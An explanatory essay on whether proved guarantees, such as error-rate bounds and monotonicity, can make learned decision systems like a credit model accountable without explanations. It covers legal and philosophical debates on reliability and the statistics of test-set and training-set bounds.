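# Theoretical guarantees as a way to hold learned decision systems accountable

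## Explanation, statistical evidence and proof as grounds for accountability

A theoretical guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. Machine learning researchers look for guarantees about learned decision systems, which decide cases using a rule fitted to past examples rather than written by a programmer. One such guarantee puts an upper limit on how often the system is wrong, and another ensures that a small change to an input does not change the answer. A proof might give people grounds for relying on a system, or for blaming its owner, even where nobody can explain its individual decisions.

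A lender might have records of 200,000 past loans, each showing what the borrower reported at the time (income, debts, payment history) and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm adjusts a model, which is a formula with perhaps millions of numerical weights, until its predictions of repayment match the records well. The lender then runs the model on every new application, approves the applicants predicted to repay and refuses the rest. No employee chose the weights, and a refused applicant could not find out the reason for the refusal by reading them.

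*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares several definitions of accountability. In Mark Bovens's definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Staffan Lindberg adds that there must be a measurable standard to judge the conduct against. Under either definition, this lender is the actor, since nobody can question or fine a model. The forum may be a regulator, a court or the refused applicant.

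Computer scientists often use a narrower definition of accountability. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, define it as being able to ascertain whether a system behaves as promised, which they regard as necessary for assigning blame. This definition suits guarantees well, because one can state a promise precisely and then try to prove it. But it leaves out the forum and the consequences, which a theorem cannot provide. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) says that any framework for accountability has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A guarantee can help settle "for what" and "under which circumstances", but law and institutions have to settle who is accountable and to whom.

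### The three tools

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) compares three tools for holding AI systems accountable: explanation, statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Mason Kortz, a lawyer at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, wrote it with colleagues for a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Most of the paper concerns explanation, while theoretical guarantees get one paragraph and a row in a table.

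An explanation, in their usage, is a description that a human can follow of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion from particular inputs. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes. Answering these questions doesn't require examining the model's internals. For example, an investigator can test whether race affected a refusal by resubmitting the application with only the race changed. However, someone must build and pay for the system that produces explanations, and a lender required to explain every decision may have to give up a more accurate model for one whose reasons are simple enough to state in a letter.

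Statistical evidence is performance measured over many cases, without a reason for any single decision. The group's examples are an automatic landing system with fewer safety incidents than human pilots and a diagnostic aid that reduces deaths. For the lender, it could be a finding that the model approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Because it combines many cases, statistical evidence can reveal discrimination that no single decision would show, but it cannot settle whether the lender wronged a particular applicant.

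The group gave three examples of theoretical guarantees. People trust encryption because it is backed by proofs, without needing an explanation or a track record. If a society has agreed on how to cast and count votes, engineers may be able to build a system that provably follows that scheme. A lottery is fair because it follows a certain process, even though nobody can fully explain how its pseudo-random numbers arise. The paper calls guarantees "a form of perfect accountability that only AI systems can provide", but adds that they require cleanly specified contexts, which are often missing in the real world.

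A cipher, a vote count and a lottery don't have to learn anything. They follow rules that people wrote down first, so the proof compares a program with a specification (the formal statement of the property) that already exists. The lender turned to data because it has no agreed rule for who deserves a loan. Even for encryption, the proofs for the widely used public-key schemes show only that breaking the scheme would mean solving some mathematical problem quickly, and it remains an assumption that nobody can. These examples therefore show that proof can replace explanation in some domains, but not that it can do so for a model with fitted weights.

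The group's table of suitable contexts reads, in condensed form:

| Tool | Well suited | Poorly suited |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantees | Problem and solution both fully formalised | Anything that resists formalising (most cases) |
| Statistical evidence | Outcomes with a complete formal definition, under strict liability; harms that society can wait for and count | Aims that nobody can formalise in advance |
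| Explanation | Incompletely specified problems, unclear aims, possibly faulty inputs | "Situations in which other forms of accountability are not possible" |

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays, whatever the reasons behind the decision. The last cell is probably a slip, because it conflicts with the paper's point that explanation may be the only tool available for problems that are hard to formalise. In the first row, guarantees are the gold standard where they apply, but they seldom do.

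### What the authors have said since

Four years later Kim and Doshi-Velez widened the comparison to five families of methods, the last of which they called properties guaranteed by design. One of their examples, the monotone model, fits the lender. Its structure ensures that raising a chosen input, with the others held constant, never moves the output in the wrong direction, so the lender could guarantee that a higher income never lowers a score. They value such guarantees because nobody needs to understand the system or expose its workings, and because little monitoring is necessary. They also warn that a guarantee generally no longer holds once its assumptions stop being true, and that forcing a model to satisfy one everywhere may make its predictions worse overall. Given that warning, their claim about monitoring seems too generous, at least for guarantees that rest on assumptions about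 the data, since somebody has to check whether those assumptions still hold.

Doshi-Velez has also become less enthusiastic about mechanistic explanations of how a model works. At a 2022 panel, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, she and Boris Babic of the University of Toronto agreed that people value such explanations too highly. Babic compared models to prescription drugs, which patients take without knowing the biochemistry because they trust the regulatory process. But the panel also heard that when outsiders can see only part of a complex model, it is hard to guarantee which process it followed, especially if its owner has reasons to mislead them. This matters for the 2017 examples of vote counting and lotteries, where people trust the process. David Weinberger, another member of the 2017 group, went further. Weinberger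 (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, holds that explanations are tools and that their absence is no failure, because a model can work without anyone knowing how. Somebody still has to establish that it works, and the other two tools, statistical evidence and proof, remain available for that.

*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023; senior author Doshi-Velez) examines two checklists for public purchasing of AI, one Canadian and one from the World Economic Forum, to see which requirements experts can verify. It lists the mathematical certification of neural networks (the layered models behind most current AI) among the matters that still need research.

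Large language models, which generate text in reply to almost any request, later made Doshi-Velez less confident in testing. *Comment of Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena L. Glassman* (2024), submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that nobody can describe in advance all the documents such a model may have to summarise. It concludes that tests before release can reveal problems but can't justify confidence, so users need help to check each output as they work. The comment supports this with argument, not an experiment, and how strongly the argument applies depends on how the system is used. The comment points out that a firm releasing a digit reader in a new country can still collect digits there and test on them. By the same reasoning, a lender can test its system on a sample of its own applicants.

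A talk by Doshi-Velez and Kortz, announced in Harvard Law School's *Denoising and Discretion* (2025), was about decisions that call for judgement more than prediction, such as whether negligence caused a workplace accident. Without an agreed right answer to count mistakes against, an error rate has no clear meaning, and neither does a proved limit on it. In these later statements, guarantees keep the narrow role they had in 2017, and if anything the work since then has made it clearer how much they do not cover.

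### The statistical vocabulary

The lender can at least check whether a borrower repaid, so it can hope for a guarantee about how often its model errs. Such a guarantee is about a population, meaning the set of cases it covers, which here is everybody who applies to this lender in the coming year. The population's distribution is how common each kind of case is, such as how many applicants are under 25 with no credit history, and what share of those repay. Draws from the population are independent when picking one case does not change the chances for the next. A thousand applicants picked at random come close to this, but a thousand employees of one factory do not, because they may all default together if the factory closes.

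Training data are the cases that the algorithm fits the model to. A model with millions of weights can nearly memorise them, so its success on them is poor evidence of how it will do on new applicants. The lender therefore sets aside test data, which are cases with known outcomes that play no part in the fitting. The error rate is the probability that the model is wrong on a new case drawn from the population. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so the lender has to estimate it. This is harder for loans because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To get test data that represent all applicants, it has to approve some at random, whatever the model predicts, and wait to see whether they repay.

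Suppose the lender does this with 1,000 applicants and finds after two years that the model was wrong about 30 of them, or 3%. The true error rate could be higher, since the sample may by chance have included unusually many easy cases. But if the true rate were 5% or more, 1,000 independent draws would produce 30 or fewer mistakes well under 1% of the time. The lender can therefore state that the error rate is below 5%, with a failure probability of 1%. The failure probability, written δ (delta), is the chance that a test of this design yields a misleading sample and leads the lender to a false guarantee. It is easy to confuse with the error rate, which is how often the model misjudges an applicant.

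### The parts of a guarantee

The lender's full guarantee would be that this version of the model, with its weights frozen on 1 March, mispredicts repayment for fewer than 5% of applicants from the population the lender sampled. The guarantee has a failure probability of 1% and assumes that the 1,000 test cases were drawn independently from that population and were not used to build or choose the model. Every guarantee has these five parts: a model, a property, a range of cases, a failure probability and a set of assumptions. Readers should ask for any that are missing.

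A proof about a model applies to one particular set of weights, so it does not cover the model after retraining. It also establishes only the property as defined, which may be weaker than it sounds. If 96% of applicants repay, a rule that approves everybody has an error rate of 4% and satisfies a guarantee that the rate is below 5%. Related properties need separate proofs. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes conditions under which a certificate for a model's predictions still holds while the accompanying explanations no longer match the model. The range of cases a guarantee covers matters as much, because an error rate below 5% across all applicants is compatible with being wrong about half of a group that makes up 4% of them.

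Other guarantees specify the property, range and failure probability differently. For the monotone model, the property is that more income never lowers the score, the range is every possible application, and the failure probability is zero because the proof relies on the model's structure rather than on a sample. However, the property compares applications that differ only in income. Someone who moves to a better-paid job also has a shorter time with their current employer, so their score may still fall.

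*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) attaches a guarantee to an explanation. Complex models are often explained by approximating them near one case with a simple formula, but it is often unclear how far from that case the approximation stays accurate. The method looks for a box, defined by an interval for each input such as income or debt, where the formula matches the model to within a chosen tolerance on at least 99% of the box. It limits δ, the probability of accepting a box that does not meet this requirement, to 1%. To test a box, the algorithm draws M points from it at random and accepts it only if the formula matches the model at every point. If the true share of matching points were below 99%, all M would match with probability less than 0.99 to the power M, which drops below 1% at M = 459. In general, for a required share ρ, M is log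 δ divided by log ρ, rounded up. When a box fails, the algorithm tries another and assigns each new attempt a smaller part of δ, so that the total probability of wrongly accepting a box stays within 1%.

Havasi and colleagues draw their points evenly across the box, so the 99% is a share of the box's volume, not of people. Real applicants could cluster in the remaining 1%, and the guarantee would still hold.

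A guarantee differs from a test score even when both come from the same 1,000 loans. The 3% score is a fact about those loans, while the 5% limit concerns applicants the lender has not yet seen and depends on assumptions that may fail. *Controllable AI* (2026) contrasts benchmark scores, which measure typical behaviour on a fixed set of tests that developers can overfit or game, with certificates, which result from a procedure showing that a particular model has a guaranteed property. The paper adds that its certificates hold for any distribution of inputs and come with the conditions under which they can fail. The monotone model's guarantee also holds for any distribution, but the lender's 5% limit depends entirely on the distribution. Both guarantees have openly stated conditions that a regulator can check.

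A certification label is evidence that someone carried out a procedure, which need not include a proof. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that under the European Union's AI Act, conformity assessment is internal for most categories of high-risk system, while an outside body assesses biometric systems. Shen and colleagues knew of early proposals for graded levels of AI certification, modelled on security standards, that nobody had yet refined or adopted. The lender could earn a label without anyone proving anything about its error rate, and proving the 5% limit would not necessarily earn it one.

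## The argument from a guarantee to trust

Suppose the lender has its guarantee and a refused applicant asks for the reason. The lender might reply that its model is wrong about very few people, so the applicant doesn't need one. That reply depends on five premises:

1. The property that the lender proved is the one that matters.
2. The bound is tight enough to be informative.
3. The proof is about the system in use.
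4. The assumptions of the proof hold in use.
5. A statement about many cases is enough for the person whom one decision affects.

If all five are true, the argument goes, the system deserves trust without explanations.

The first four can each fail separately. The lender may have limited its wrong predictions of repayment, while applicants worry about wrongful refusals. Its 5% limit is so loose that a rule that approves everybody would meet it, and retraining the model would void the proof. Assumptions can also fail without anyone noticing. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes how an Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch. Its engineers had reused a guidance module from Ariane 4 that converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. Ariane 5 flew differently, and after about 37 seconds the number was too large to store.

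Even a correctly proved theorem about the right system would not settle the fifth premise, because that premise is about what one person should accept based on facts about other people.

### The case that reliability is enough

Medicine offers the best precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anybody knew how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium for half a century without being sure why it steadies mood. Patients who take these drugs rely on results from many other patients. Some treatments with convincing explanations turned out to be harmful. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Researchers expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial those who took it developed the disease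 more often. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because nobody can explain it, more patients will go undiagnosed.

The comparison has limits. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. They also point out that people decide how an algorithm works. Another limit is that a patient and a doctor both want the patient to recover, whereas a lender can profit from a model that treats some applicants badly.

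Philosophers have developed the case for reliability into a general theory. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every element that bears on whether its result is justified. Large computer simulations are opaque to everyone, since no human could follow every step. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept this and look for justification outside the program. They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more probable that the next cup will be good, which a lucky good cup from an unreliable machine does not. In Durán and Formanek's version of the theory, computational reliabilism, the process is a computation.

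Goldman did not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree;
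- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

They rank verification and validation above expert knowledge because mathematics supports them, but they offer no way to measure how much reliability each source adds. They also admit that the methods for establishing reliability must themselves be reliable, and that they cannot say where this chain ends. A theoretical guarantee improves on both points because it quantifies reliability and ends the chain at a list of assumptions that people can inspect.

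Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine, using the example of an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They also argue that explanations don't solve the problem of opacity. The explanation of an opaque model usually comes from a second program that approximates the model, so a doctor needs a reason to believe the second program is correct and faces the same problem again. This objection applies to approximations, but not to a model simple enough to read directly or to the test of resubmitting an application with one input changed.

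Even so, Durán and Jongsma don't endorse the fifth premise. They hold that a justified belief in the output is "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it. If an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby is at higher risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and the algorithm's reliability can't determine which of them is right. Similarly, a guarantee might justify the lender's belief that an applicant will probably default, but it wouldn't determine how probable default must be for a refusal to be fair.

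Durán has since made the theory more demanding. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on AUC, the chance that it ranks a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group. Durán reads this score as being right about 95% of the time, which is not quite the same. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not merely memorised the photos.

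Durán nevertheless considers the network unreliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects criminality with the distance between someone's eyes. On this view, reliability requires sound technical performance, a basis in scientific knowledge and scrutiny by the relevant communities. These requirements make computational reliabilism more plausible but less useful to the lender, because a theorem about the error rate covers only part of the technical performance. A proved limit on how often Wu and Zhang's network misclassifies photos would not have answered Durán's objection.

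### Two lenders with the same error rate

Two hypothetical lenders each have the same 10,000 applicants every year, of whom 9,600 would repay. Each lender has proved that its error rate is at most 2%, and each makes 200 mistakes a year, all of them refusals of people who would have repaid. The first lender's mistakes fall at random. The second lender's model refuses the same 200 people every time, perhaps because they earn their wages in cash and the model treats irregular deposits as a bad sign.

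An auditor who tested randomly drawn applicants once each could not tell these lenders apart. Each draw has a 2% chance of finding a mistake at either lender, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20, and the same proof would work for both. Yet over five years the first lender spreads its 1,000 wrongful refusals over about 960 people, nearly all of whom it refuses only once, while the second wrongly refuses 200 people five times each. At the first lender, the chance that a particular creditworthy applicant is wrongly refused five times in a row is about four in a billion.

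Real models are more like the second lender. A model with frozen weights normally gives the same answer to the same application, so applying again does not help, and neither does applying to another bank that bought the same model.

An applicant who knows only that they are one of the 10,000 has a 2% chance of a wrongful refusal at either lender, and the reliabilist is right that the guarantee gives that person a reason for confidence. But applicants who earn cash wages also know that about themselves, and the second lender's model is wrong about them every time. To reassure them, the lender would need a separate limit for cash earners, and no method can prove a useful limit for every possible kind of applicant without further assumptions about the data.

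The 2% can mislead people even when the mistakes are random. Each lender refuses the 400 applicants who would default and 200 who would not, so one refusal in three is a mistake. Refused applicants are the people most likely to ask for reasons, and the relevant figure for them is 33%. A lender could instead prove a limit on that figure, which would be more honest towards them, but the proof still would not show which of the 600 refusals were mistakes.

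The second lender's mistakes are in one respect easier to fix, because they share a cause that someone might find from an explanation that mentioned irregular deposits. At the first lender, an explanation would be useless because nothing in the applicant's file caused the refusal, but running the application again would usually correct the mistake. Explanations are therefore most useful where errors are systematic, which is also where an average error rate is least informative about one person.

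### What the refused applicant still lacks

Suppose a credit file contains a default that belongs to someone else with the same name. The model processes the file correctly and predicts that the applicant will not repay. This mistake is one of the 2%, so the guarantee still holds and gives the lender no reason to investigate. The applicant learns nothing about their case, has no specific claim to contest and cannot correct the input.

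Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, distinguish the questions that different people have about such a system. Its builders want to know whether it works as intended. The person affected wants to know "Am I being treated fairly?" and what they could do differently next time. A proved error rate helps to answer the builders' question. The applicant does not need a full explanation to correct the file. If the lender showed them the file, they could spot the stranger's default without learning how much weight the model gave it. An employee with the power to reconsider the decision could then correct it.

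Other problems are harder to see from the file. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black-box algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on judgements about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither doctor nor patient can examine those judgements. Another imagined algorithm correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer, but still does so after the factory closes. Some patients then have unnecessary surgery, which is hard to detect because nobody sees what would have happened without it. They argue that only randomised trials could expose the error. Wrongful refusals are hard for a lender to detect for the same reason, since it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

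Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, reply that computational reliabilism allows new indicators of reliability and gives different degrees of trust. They add that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. This is a large concession, because the applicant with the wrong default needs someone to check the inputs, and a fully automated lender employs nobody to do that. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the arguments against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

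Studies of patients' attitudes give the reliabilists some support. Durán and Jongsma cite a few qualitative studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included its reliability, better diagnosis, proper training for doctors and keeping doctors involved. They therefore doubt that transparency matters as much for public acceptance as many people suppose. But because these patients also wanted a doctor involved, their answers are poor evidence that they would accept reliability alone. A patient's general willingness to use a system also doesn't show what someone would want after a wrongful refusal.

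### Whether machine explanations do any better

If explanations also fail the refused applicant, the lender might argue that it loses nothing by leaving them out. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, provide the legal basis for such an argument. They find that giving reasons has four functions in law:

- It leads to better and more just decisions, because people who must justify themselves take more care.
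- It supports due process, by helping people to challenge a decision.
- It respects the person affected, and the decision-maker too, as someone who acts for reasons.
- It strengthens the decision-maker's authority, by making decisions easier to accept.

They argue that machine-generated explanations fail at the first three, which work by influencing a human decision-maker. A model does not deliberate more carefully because another program will describe its output afterwards. Machine explanations do well only at strengthening authority, and the three authors consider this dangerous because a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a bad decision.

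The argument is convincing about care in deciding, although a duty to explain could still make the people who build a model more careful. It is less convincing about due process. An applicant who learns that the model counted a default against them can object that the default is not theirs, and the objection is equally valid whether the reason came from a person or a program.

The explanation has to be accurate, and many are not. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that simple approximations of a complex model can mislead people who don't know where the approximation breaks down. In an example they borrow, someone believes that a six-legged, four-winged creature is a bee. If told that it has three wings, they will probably still think it is a bee, since it may have lost one. If told that it has two, they may decide it is a fly. No single weight for "number of wings" can represent that reasoning.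 Similarly, a lender that explains a decision by giving each input one weight could mislead an applicant about how a change in income would affect the decision.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) also warn, in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, that explanations after the fact can give people a false sense of control. Others may then blame those people for failing to change the outcome, while the developers escape responsibility. The paper supports this with earlier research on how people blame machines, not with a direct test of refused applicants.

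An explanation can also be faithful to the model but wrong about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) imagines two models with identical, perfectly accurate outputs, where only one model has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. A scientist who reads a faithful explanation of either model has equally good grounds for her belief about the phenomenon, but in one case the belief is false. This is a serious problem for science, but it matters less to a loan applicant, who is disputing how the lender reached a decision and does not need a true theory of why people default.

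These criticisms weaken the case for relying on machine explanations, but they do not support the fifth premise. The applicant still needs a way to find and correct a mistake, and an error rate does not provide one.

### Reliabilism since 2025

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity began the debate, also objected that some errors are too rare to affect a system's statistics but too serious to ignore. For example, a face-recognition system with an excellent record might place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Humphreys held that a single such error can be enough reason to stop calling the system reliable. Durán replies that serious errors occur when an indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he sets out conditions under which people should suspend or revise their assessment. This is sensible advice for whoever maintains the system, but it concerns whether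 experts may still call the system reliable, while the innocent suspect needs them to reconsider one identification.

Ramón Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions how the theory can do without knowledge of a system's inner features and its errors. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) develops the point about errors, arguing that rigorous use of a model requires knowing how and why it fails, but not necessarily inspecting its inner workings. Users can instead assess the larger procedure around the model, provided they know enough about the conditions in which errors occur to filter its outputs. For example, if the second lender discovered that its mistakes fall on cash earners, it could send their applications to an employee. It would need to know where the errors occur, and the 2% limit does not show this.

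Somebody then has to decide what happens when the employee and the model disagree. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that the theory cannot yet resolve such conflicts. The example of the two lenders suggests one reason: an employee who makes more mistakes than the model overall may still be much better at judging cash earners. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes counting complementarity as a further indicator of reliability. Complementarity is roughly the ability of people and AI to do better together than either does alone. A lender that adopted this idea would need evidence about the whole procedure, including its staff, and a theorem about the model would be only part of that evidence.

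Schmidt and Blatt (2026) make the most substantial revision in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, arguing that reliability is a property of a system and its user together. When a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. They also argue that the required standard rises with the moral stakes, and that error rates for particular social groups matter as well as the overall rate. Both of these changes would count against the second lender.

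Schmidt and Blatt accept that most users and affected people cannot assess reliability for themselves. They propose that independent certifiers do it, using a "construction model" that lists the main design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency, though the certifier needs it more than the applicant does. Certification is a realistic way to establish the first four premises for people who will never read a proof. But a certifier assesses the system and how people use it, and has no reason to check an individual applicant's file for errors, such as a default that belongs to someone else.

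## Bounds on the error rate

The lender's guarantee is useful only if its bound is tight enough to be informative, which was the second of the five premises. There are two ways to prove an upper bound on an error rate. One is to test the finished model on cases that were not used to build it. The other is to take the model's error on the training data and add a penalty for its complexity, because a complex model can fit the training data without predicting new cases well. Both assume that the cases are drawn independently from the population the guarantee covers.

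### Testing on fresh cases

Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 fresh cases wrong, or 5%. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For test errors it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of test cases and ln is the natural logarithm. With 10,000 cases and a failure probability of 5%, the square root comes to 0.0122, so the error rate is at most about 6.2%. Halving this penalty takes four times as many cases.

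Hoeffding's formula is simple but gives a loose bound when errors are rare, because counts of rare events vary less than it allows for. The exact binomial bound, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced in 1934, is tighter. If a model makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases, the bound is the highest error rate that would still give at least a δ chance of 500 or fewer mistakes, which is about 5.4%. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) point out in *Bound to Disagree* that no tighter bound is possible, since the calculation finds the worst case exactly. For the lender's model, which made 30 mistakes on 1,000 test cases, the exact bound at a failure probability of 1% is about 4.5%, while Hoeffding's is 7.8% and would not have supported the 5% limit.

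Neither formula includes the number of weights. A tester needs only the model's answers, so the same 10,000 cases work equally well for a trillion-weight model behind a company's web interface and for a model simple enough to write on one page.

Ruling out very rare failures takes many trials. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because ln(20) is about 3. A hundred failure-free trials support a limit of only 3%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. A lender with 10,000 applicants a year would need three centuries to collect three million cases. Havasi and colleagues' 459 matching points came from the same calculation, with a limit of 1% and a 1% chance in place of 5%. The calculation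 also applies to aviation regulators, who ask for guarantees about performance on unseen data. A lender that wants a separate limit for each of many groups needs enough cases in every group.

### Using the same test data again

These bounds hold for a model that the lender chose before seeing any test results. If the lender instead tests 1,000 models on the same 100 cases and keeps the best, and all of them answer yes or no at random, the best will get about 66 right by luck. Applying Hoeffding's bound to its 34% error rate at 95% confidence gives an upper limit of about 46%, but the model's true error rate is 50%.

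Dividing the failure probability among the models fixes this. If each of the 1,000 bounds fails with probability at most δ/1,000, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. In the formula, ln(1,000/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), and the limit on the lucky guesser's error rate rises to about 56%, which is correct. With 10,000 test cases, the same correction raises the penalty from 1.2 percentage points to 2.2, so comparing a fixed list of models loosens the bound only slightly.

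Reusing a test set requires a much larger correction to the error bound if each new model depends on how the last one scored. A team that sees an exact score out of 10,000 after each test could build a different model in response to each possible score. That allows about 10,000 different second models, 10,000 third models for each of those, and so on. The correction has to cover every model the team might have built, and after 100 rounds it is about 21 percentage points. If the team learns only whether each model passed or failed, each test has two possible results instead of about 10,000, and the correction after 100 rounds is about 6 points. These are worst cases, and most teams' test results are probably much less distorted. But nobody can tell from the final score which teams those are, so the safe policy is to keep one test set unused until the model is final and then use it once.

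### Bounds from the training data

A learning algorithm reuses data on a much larger scale, because it searches an enormous range of models for one that does well on the training cases. The remedy still works as long as δ can be divided sensibly among all the models the search could have produced.

One way is to divide it by file size. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a format for writing models as strings of bits, in which no complete file is the beginning of another. A model whose file has b bits gets a share of δ equal to 2 to the power −b. In any such format the shares add up to at most 1, so the total failure probability stays within δ. Putting each share into Hoeffding's formula gives the description-length bound:

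true error rate ≤ training error + √( (b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where n is now the number of training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ this holds for every model at once, so it does not matter how the algorithm searched. The idea behind it is that there are few short files, so a model with a short file is unlikely to fit the training cases by luck.

A network of 10 million weights, each stored in 16 bits, makes a file of 160 million bits. With a million training examples, the penalty is about 7.4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. Compressing the network to 100,000 bits would reduce the penalty to about 0.19, or 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would require a file of about 7,200 bits, less than a kilobyte. As a rough rule, the bound is vacuous for any model whose file has more than 2.9 bits per training example.

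The bound also applies only to the compressed model, which usually makes more mistakes than the original. Bazinet and colleagues extend it to the original by using cases without known outcomes. If two models give different answers to at most 1% of the population, their error rates differ by at most 1 point, and measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing which answer is right. This would help the lender, which has plenty of applications but must wait two years for outcomes. Suppose it retrains its model, and the old and new versions disagree on 30 of 3,000 recent applications from the same population. The exact binomial bound limits their disagreement to about 1.5%. Adding this to the old model's 4.5% limit gives a 6% limit for the new model without waiting for outcomes, with a total failure probability of 2%.

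### Other measures of complexity

The oldest approach, from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, measures a whole family of models instead of a single model. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of cases for which it can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Rules that approve everyone above some income have a VC dimension of 1, because with two applicants no such rule can approve the poorer and refuse the richer. Rules that add up ten weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off have a VC dimension of 11. For these rules and a million training cases, a standard form of the VC bound on the error rate is the training error plus about 1.2 percentage points.

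Bounds based on VC dimension work badly for neural networks, which are often flexible enough to fit training data with random labels. If a family of networks can fit every labelling of the training cases, its VC dimension is at least the number of cases and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it does not rule out an error rate of 100 per cent. Bounds that measure complexity by the size of the weights have done no better. Bazinet and colleagues computed one for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and the resulting upper bound on the error rate was 314 million per cent.

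VC bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training error and true error are close for every model in a family at once. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that this approach may be unable to explain why deep networks succeed, even if the family is narrowed to the models that the training algorithm tends to produce. They built classification tasks on which trained networks made few mistakes on new data. For each trained network they then constructed a second data set that looked like an ordinary draw from the same population, but on which the network got nearly everything wrong. The narrowed family therefore contained a model whose error on a typical-looking sample was far from its true error, and a bound that must cover every such gap is nearly vacuous. The networks themselves generalised well, so the result concerned the method of proof. It left room for bounds on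 compressed copies of networks, where much of the later progress came.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea of file size. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a prior P, which spreads probability over the possible models. Training then produces a second distribution, Q, concentrated on models that fit the data. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues use, for error rates,

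average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over models drawn from Q. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that were improbable under P. If Q is a single model that had probability 2 to the power −b under P, then KL is b × ln 2 and the formula is almost the description-length bound. If Q covers many models, the guarantee applies to a system that picks one of them at random for every case, which few lenders would want to run. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to obtain informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples, but those bounds also applied to networks picked at random in this way.

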